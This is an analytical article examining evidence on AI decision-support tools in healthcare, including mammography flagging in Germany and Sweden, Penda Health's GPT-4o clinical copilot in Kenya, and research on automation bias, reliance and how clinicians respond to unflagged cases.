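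There are records for both groups of what radiologists did with tagged exams. The percentages here are of tagged exams, not of all women in the group.

| Exams the model classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

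Radiologists in the AI group did not treat the tag as final, because they sent one tagged exam in 19 to a conference. The simulation had assumed that they would send none. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" in a useful way, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The raw counts do not support that idea, since tagged women were recalled slightly more often in the AI group.

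The last row looks more worrying. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among its tagged exams, but it found 20. One possible explanation is that radiologists who saw the tag looked at the exam for 16 seconds and missed cancers.

The numbers can't establish that. With 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in twenty. The groups were also self-selected, which could create the same pattern. A radiologist might open a tagged exam in Vara's viewer, notice something odd and switch to her old software for the better zoom. If her colleague had not used Vara's viewer either, the exam and any cancer in it would count towards the control group. The figures also include only the cancers that were found, so a low figure could mean that radiologists missed some or that there were fewer to find, and only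 follow-up of the women can distinguish the two.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Adjusted detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, and recalls 15% below. This is because, in the AI group, it took 95 recalls of tagged women to find one cancer, compared with about six recalls of other women. The scenario was hypothetical, and they wrote that somebody should first define and evaluate a setting in which AI-supported reading can replace human double reading.

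The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they do now. In the AI group, about 6 in every 1,000 exams led to a cancer diagnosis. If the tagged exams were removed, the figure would be about 16 in every 1,000.

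## A language model that interrupts clinicians only on suspected errors

The German breast-screening software looks only for breast cancer, and only on mammograms, and radiologists saw its warning on average about once a month. AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health in Kenya, uses a language model to check nearly everything a clinician writes during a primary care visit, from the patient's complaint to the prescription. It found something it rated as serious in more than a third of visits.

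Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that together handle over 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers see most of the patients. They train for three years, work a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

### Version 1, a button

The first version appeared in February 2024 as a button in the electronic medical record. Clinicians who wanted a second opinion clicked it, chose a kind of feedback and read the model's reply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that they used it in about 60% of visits. That figure probably refers to a late month or a narrower set of visits, because *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga et al., 2026) counted every visit over eight months of 2024 and found that use rose from 4% to 47%.

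A button relies on clinicians to ask for advice when they are unsure. Obong’o and colleagues interviewed staff and found that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. A tool that runs only when clinicians press a button therefore can't catch mistakes they don't suspect they are making.

Clinicians who did click often left their notes unchanged. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used version 1. They found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, but clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of consultations. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of them. In about 118 other cases, the model's reply helped reduce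 or remove a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

### Version 2 and the choice of moment

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that nobody had to ask for it. Whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record and moves to another field, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions include Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own protocols and worked examples. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

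- green, a tick that means no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red, a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue, although she doesn't have to follow it

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia, but whose clinician had entered only bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis. The model flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it. In Irandoust's terms, the model is closer to an analytical critic than a differential one, since it looks for faults in what the clinician has written.

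Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take it back. But if the check runs too early, a half-finished note looks much like a careless one. As a compromise, Penda ran the check when the clinician left a field.

Even this trigger fired too early at first. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the field she was in. The software then checked her unfinished sentence, which could produce another red alert and restart the cycle. Engineers fixed this by excluding such clicks from the trigger.

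The timing of the alerts also depended on when clinicians wrote their notes. Some wrote them after the patient had collected the medicine, when an alert about the prescription was of little use. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

### The threshold and the green tick

Unlike the X-ray tools, AI Consult has no numerical score, so Penda set its thresholds by rewriting the instructions and the examples of what should get each colour. For instance, it added examples so that missing vital signs would produce a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

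At first, missing details in the patient's history also triggered far too many red alerts. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to write histories very differently, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It later removed warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take. The first design had only red alerts, and Penda added yellow ones for problems worth mentioning that didn't justify an interruption.

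In early testing, the screen stayed blank when the model flagged nothing, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. They could not tell whether the check had finished or was still running. Any selective tool can have this problem, and the green tick solved it by showing that the check had finished.

But the tick can also look like approval. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, compared the tool to a superior who says "you could do better there" or "you're doing okay". A clinician who reads the tick as the latter may stop looking for problems, which would be a mistake if the model often misses them.

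### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and recording the colours but displaying nothing.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their counts for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. The difference is too small to matter and probably comes from two swapped digits.

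The main results come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which group a visit belonged to or that the study was about AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Penda treated the first month as a settling-in period, and the headline figures cover the following seven weeks.

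| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors, first month | Reduction in errors, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

In absolute terms, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. By this measure, the tool reduced errors but did not prevent most of them.

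When two of the physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only "fair", between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups and is unlikely to create one, so the low agreement is less of a problem than it sounds.

Note length is a bigger worry. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The raters saw only the notes, so if two clinicians examine a child equally well, the one who writes down more of what she did will probably get the better score.

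OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Randomisation and blinding prevent much of the bias this could cause in the comparison, but not bias in the choice of what to measure.

The extra care also lengthened the median visit, from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered these questions.

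### Getting clinicians to act on a red alert

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians used the advice was the "left in red" rate. A visit is left in red if the final check on any part of it is red, which usually means the clinician missed the alert or dismissed it without fixing the problem. The same rate could be calculated for clinicians who never saw an alert, because the tool ran in shadow mode for them.

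At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference. This was partly because many clinics were sending requests at once, so replies were slow and red alerts did not always appear. During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit. The model had issued several red alerts during the visit, recommending oxygen and a closer look at the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

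Engineers brought the average response time to under three seconds. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers went through real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also sent every clinician in the AI group their left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their rank. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. These measures overlapped, so the study can't show whether the faster software, the coaching or the ranking contributed most to the fall.

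Ranking clinicians by the share of visits they leave in red is risky because they can clear an alert either by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the note. Both lower the rate, but only the first directly changes the patient's care. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians were leaving no visits in red. Some alerts are wrong, so a rate of zero could mean excellent care or too much deference to the model. The highest rates rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect those clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool.

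Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may partly have learned what to put in a note to avoid a red alert. Hiding the alerts from them for a few weeks and observing their visits would help to distinguish these explanations.

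The raters' scores suggest that the colours are related to errors. The table shows how often the raters found an error in a part of the visit, by that part's final colour. It includes both groups. For clinicians without the tool, it uses the colours that were hidden from them.

| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
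| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For tests, the colours did not indicate where the errors were. In the other categories, errors were least common under green, but even there the physicians found fault with one diagnosis in five and one treatment in three. The raters disagreed enough that some of these may not have been real errors. Still, a clinician who takes the tick to mean that her treatment is right will be wrong quite often.

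### The 2026 trial

The 2025 study could provide little evidence on whether patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a trial designed to find out. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

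The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning researchers randomised clinical officers and each patient's group depended on who treated them. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 under 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted without knowing who had used the tool.

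Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

These two results point in opposite directions, and news coverage differed in which one it reported. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, 2.2% against 2.0%.

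### How adjustment reversed the direction

Both can be correct if, for example, one of two clinics has sicker patients and most of its patients happen to see officers who have the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 fail (1.5%) |
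| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 fail (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 fail (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients came from the clinic where failure is more common. This is Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis would favour the tool because it compares patients mainly with others at the same clinic.

The real trial was similarly unbalanced. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. With only about 100 officers to randomise, and some clinics much busier than others, this can happen by chance. The trial's model adjusted for differences between clinics and between individual officers. If failures were more common at the clinics where a larger share of patients saw an officer with the tool, that would explain the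 reversal.

The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis and is the fairer comparison, but it is still very uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

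The panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The tool did not clearly improve the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which more than covered the 4 cents the model cost to run.

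### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts, along with what the clinician did next.

| Panel's view of the advice | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partially in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in 28.4% of cases and unjustified in 71.6%.

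That last figure is much larger than the share who ignored the advice, so the panel must also have objected to many clinicians who followed some of it. Even if it rejected every case of full adherence and every case of complete non-adherence, it must have faulted at least half of the partial responses to reach 716. The typical problem seems to have been that clinicians followed the easy part of a suggestion and left the rest.

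The panel saw the notes and the model's advice but not the patient. A clinician may have had a good reason that she didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test. In other cases the reason may have been in the notes. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool kept marking injections red even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. So some of the 71.6% were probably reasonable decisions, though it would be surprising if most were.

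A more capable model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but the panel already rated nine in ten alerts mostly or definitely appropriate. What happened after an alert had much more room for improvement. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 study added coaching and ranking, and treatment errors there had barely fallen before these began.

### Why better ratings did not produce better outcomes

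The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Its designers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool instead cut failures by 13%, the same proportion by which treatment errors fell in the 2025 study, the group with the tool would have had about 12 fewer failures than the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

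Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes, because many common conditions clear up without treatment. The two studies' results fit this. Physicians saw treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients, so at least 24 in 25 of those errors had no consequence that the trial would have counted. Some could matter later, since a problem such as untreated high blood pressure rarely causes trouble within two weeks.

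The outcome measure may sometimes count good care as a failure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If a clinician responds to an alert by not prescribing a useless antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to come back with the same cough, which could count as a treatment failure.

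The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined each patient independently and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. These blinded comparisons covered only 491 of the visits, because a software error had fixed the order of the plans in the earlier ones.

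The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes rated the revised plans higher, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

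Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers who read notes can judge whether a record is internally consistent, but can't know what the clinician missed or left out. If the clinician never listened to a child's chest, for example, a diagnosis of a cold still fits the notes. This limitation applies to the ratings in both Penda studies and to the model, which can check only what the clinician has typed.

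The Nigerian result is an imperfect guide to Penda's tool because the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, they knew that a physician would treat the patient, and the model commented on every case instead of interrupting only for serious problems. An alert can also change the examination itself, which a revised plan on paper cannot do. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold, until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

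The small sample is enough to explain the trial's result, even if the tool helps. But the Nigerian study is a good reason to think that the 13% and 16% reductions in errors overstate how much care improved. Penda could check this by having a second clinician examine a few hundred patients from each group on the same day, at a fraction of the cost of a trial with 139,000 people.

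## Attention to the cases that are not flagged

A tool that warns only occasionally leaves most cases unflagged, and some of those are dangerous. At Penda, physicians found fault with one in three treatments that ended with a green tick. In these cases the patient depends on how carefully the professional looks, and the absence of a warning gives the professional a reason to look less carefully.

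### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes two ways people can respond to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance is the tendency to hold back when there is no alert. A radiologist who recalls a woman because her mammogram was flagged is complying, and one who glances at an unflagged mammogram and moves on is relying.

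In theory, compliance should depend on how often warnings are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of a warning is correct. False alarms should therefore make people slower to respond to warnings (the "cry wolf" effect), while misses should make them check more when there is no warning.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that required mental arithmetic to read, and pressed a key when the reading left its safe range. One group had no alarm. The other three groups each had a different alarm. One was always right, one gave false alarms, and one missed failures. Each faulty alarm was wrong on 32 of 80 trials.

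Misses did not affect compliance. After a correct alarm, students with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect one (0.41). Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they double-checked the gauge.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, but they kept checking it and their steering got worse. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked the eyes of pilots flying simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found a similar shift of attention towards the gauges when false alarms were frequent.

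Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that false alarms are easy to notice. The user looks, finds nothing wrong and trusts the whole system less, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. In their experiment, the screen flashed red or green after every 30-second trial, so students soon learned about misses too. A radiologist learns within days or weeks that a flag was false, but may wait a year or more to learn that an unflagged mammogram contained a cancer. Her reliance could therefore stay high even if the software misses many cancers.

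### When less attention is reasonable

Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software flags 80% of the women with cancer and 5% of the women without it.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 54.5 | 945.5 | 1,000 |
| Cancers | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 88 | 1.3 | 6 |

A flagged exam is about 70 times as likely to show a cancer as an unflagged one, so the radiologist should spend more time on flagged exams. Suppose ten extra seconds per exam raise the share of cancers she finds by 20 percentage points. Finding one more cancer would then take 2.3 hours of extra reading without flags, but 11 hours if she spent the extra time on unflagged exams alone. The shorter reading times for exams tagged as normal in the German programme may therefore be partly sensible.

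It is hard for a radiologist to know how much less attention she can safely give to unflagged exams, because she learns very little about this from experience. In this example, 99.9% of unflagged exams are free of cancer. The figure would be 99.7% if the software caught only half of the cancers, and 99.4% if it were switched off. If she reads 5,000 exams a year, about 6 cancers would go unflagged with the software in this example, and 15 with software that catches half. She would learn about many of those only later, if at all.

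Flags can also reduce the total number of cancers she finds. Suppose she finds 80% of cancers without the software and 90% of those it flags. To do better overall with flags, the share of unflagged cancers she finds must be greater than

(0.80 − 0.80 × 0.90) ÷ 0.20 = 0.40

If she finds exactly 40% of the unflagged cancers, she finds 4.32 flagged cancers and 0.48 unflagged ones, a total of 4.8, the same as without flags. This threshold depends heavily on the share of cancers the software flags. If it flagged only half of them, she would have to find more than 70% of the rest to do better than without flags. If it flagged 90%, she would do slightly better even if she found none of the rest.

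This calculation treats all cancers as equally important and ignores false alarms and reading time. It also assumes that she finds 90% of flagged cancers no matter how many false flags she sees, although the experiment with the gauge suggests that false flags would make her less responsive.

The 40% threshold may also leave less margin than it seems to, because cancers that software misses are probably harder for people to find too. If she finds 85% of the cancers the software flags and only 60% of the others when working unaided, her unaided total is still 80% and the threshold is still 40%. But her detection rate for unflagged cancers then starts at 60% instead of 80%, so it can fall by only 20 percentage points, rather than 40, before reaching the threshold.

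The assumption that flags catch 80% of cancers is realistic for some products if the count includes cancers that radiologists missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment. If about a quarter of cancers are interval cancers, the top score covers between 76% and 81% of the total.

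### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is the older name for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Early versions marked most exams. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used British-style double-read films from 1996, 64% of cases had at least one mark. Readers were much more likely to recall women whose films had marks, but that alone doesn't show that the marks influenced them, since the readers may have found the same areas suspicious without the marks.

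Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In a Boston experiment described in Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, people searched images less completely with CAD than without it. They spent more time on marked areas and less elsewhere, and the loss on unmarked targets roughly cancelled the gain on marked ones.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found the same change in eye movements among radiologists, but their accuracy improved. With AI support, they looked longer at suspicious areas of mammograms and less at the rest of the breast. The paper calls this a more efficient search. Whether a narrower search is efficient or careless depends mostly on how often the software marks the right place.

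*Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, describes tracking the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the team's results, published in July 2026. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, and they looked at the cancers less often.

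In the example above, a fall of that size would leave the radiologist finding 48% of unflagged cancers instead of 80%. She would still find 81.6% of all cancers, slightly more than without flags. But if the unflagged cancers are harder to find and she would have found only 60% of them unaided, the same fall would leave her finding 28% of them and 77.6% of all cancers. So an effect as large as the one Chen's team found could make the software either slightly useful or slightly harmful.

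Ten readers is a small sample, and people who know they are in an experiment may read differently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research but does not consider the harm demonstrated.

Software marks can lead people to search less and also to misjudge what they find. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign if the software had marked something else. A strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance, but a milder one had no effect.

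### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, whether they are looking for weapons in luggage or cancers in mammograms. Flagging should worsen this low-prevalence effect on unflagged exams, because only 1.3 per 1,000 of them show cancer, compared with 6 per 1,000 of all exams. A reader could go for months without seeing a cancer among the unflagged exams.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in searches for rare targets. People were more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the area the software had marked. But when they searched for a range of targets with CAD, rarity no longer increased their errors. Rarity may therefore affect radiologists less when they check a chest X-ray for many conditions than when they check a mammogram for cancer.

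Nobody appears to have measured how much further performance falls when the cancer rate drops from 6 per 1,000 to 1.3 per 1,000. Readers may already treat cancer as very rare at 6 per 1,000, in which case the lower rate would change little. An experiment would have to show each reader thousands of images, which is probably why laboratory studies use much higher rates.

### What people infer from a missing warning

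A study of news headlines is a close analogy, though its participants were members of the public judging whether a claim was true, not professionals searching for something. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people recruited through Mechanical Turk a mix of true and false political headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with a control group who saw no warnings, those participants believed the marked headlines less and the unmarked ones slightly more. The increase was about a third as large as the decrease.

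The effect was larger in a second experiment, where 1,568 people decided whether they would share headlines and the warning was the word "FALSE" in red.

| Headlines | No warnings | Some false headlines marked |
|---|---|---|
| False, marked | not applicable | 16.1% would share |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% |

It was rational for readers to believe unmarked headlines more. Half of the headlines were true, but after the researchers marked 12 of the 16 false ones, 16 of the remaining 20 were true. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that even a perfectly logical reader would raise her estimate of the chance that an unmarked headline is true. The harm is that readers also believe the four unmarked false headlines more, just as an exam with an unflagged cancer seems safer because most unflagged exams are cancer-free.

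The researchers fixed this problem for headlines by also adding a "TRUE" label to those that had been checked and found accurate. People could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines, and they were slightly less willing to share them than the control group was.

That remedy carries over to medicine only in part. Screening software normally checks every exam, so an unflagged exam is like a headline that someone has checked and passed, not an unchecked one. Marking it as clear confirms the inference that it passed. *The message matters* tested this with simple written messages next to mammograms, in searches where cancers were rare. Participants missed more cancers when no message appeared, and they over-relied on the software more when every image had a message, including "no recall" on those the software classified as clear. A green tick could also increase over-reliance.

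An explicit label is more useful for what the software didn't check. A chest X-ray tool that looks only for nodules leaves a broken rib unmarked, and a radiologist who isn't thinking about the tool's limits could take the missing mark to mean the rib is intact. Similarly, clinicians in Jabbour's study left more patients untreated when a prediction was missing. A label reading "not checked for fractures" would remove the ambiguity, as the "TRUE" labels did.

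### The Swedish MASAI trial

Laboratory studies can show that attention shifts, but not whether patients are worse off. The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For exams scored 8 or above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only after reading the images themselves.

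The trial's designers deliberately let radiologists see the score from the start. They wanted a "beneficial bias", in which knowing that cancer was unlikely would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and knowing that it was likely would help them avoid missing tumours. Researchers who study automation bias worry about this kind of shift.

If radiologists had paid too little attention to low-scoring exams, we would expect more women to have developed interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the earlier figures and the interval-cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

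| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly counts as "non-inferior". It makes a large net harm unlikely but doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

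The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Because the trial was randomised, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Yet screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain some of the gap, but most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

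The trial also can't show what happened to attention on the low-scoring exams, because gains on the high-scoring ones could hide losses there. The software never scored the control group's mammograms. If the researchers used it to score them now, they could compare interval cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7 in both groups. That comparison would keep the benefit of randomisation, but it couldn't separate the effect of having one reader instead of two from the effect of that reader knowing the score was low.

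MASAI shows that a whole system can do well even when its designers encourage radiologists to treat low-scoring exams differently. The radiologists were experienced, and most read more than 5,000 exams a year. They also resisted the software, recalling only 38.9% of women with roughly the top 1% of scores despite instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

### Expecting a check

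Disagreement prompts could weaken the first reading. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment with non-experts to look for this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* later found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the software's marks than when they saw the marks immediately. Searching first made them miss more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%), but they found enough of the other cancers to more than offset this.

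That is good evidence for showing marks second, but weaker evidence that people keep up their effort, because the comparison group saw the marks at once. People who knew no check would follow might have searched harder still.

Professional tennis provides a comparison of that kind. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show on a large screen where the ball had landed. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's output, as radiologists do before a disagreement prompt. Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye to record matches before they allowed challenges, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) could measure officials' mistakes with and without the prospect of a check. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, their paper, revised in November 2026, covers 698 men's matches.

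The officials did not become careless when players could challenge their calls. Their error rate on balls landing within 10 centimetres of a line was 1.1 percentage points lower, though this difference could be due to chance. The improvement was larger (2.3 percentage points) on shots other than serves, where the ball is slower and extra concentration might help more.

However, the kind of mistake changed. Officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often than before on balls that landed up to 2 centimetres out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often on balls that landed just inside the line. Almog and colleagues think this happened because the two mistakes had different consequences. When an official wrongly calls "in" during a rally, Hawk-Eye settles the point, but a wrong "out" stops play, and the umpire must decide in front of a crowd whether to replay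 the point or award it. Within matches, officials also shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and did so more strongly after a wrong "out".

The shift increased errors on very close serves by 7.3 points. The whole comparison is weakened by the fact that tournaments chose when to adopt Hawk-Eye. Among only the tournaments observed both before and after adoption, the shift towards "in" was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

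Radiologists may respond differently from line judges. A wrong line call appears on a screen in front of thousands of people, while a disagreement prompt is usually private, so radiologists have less embarrassment to offset the reassurance that the system may catch their mistakes. Radiologists can also save time by shortening their readings, but line judges can't finish sooner by watching less.

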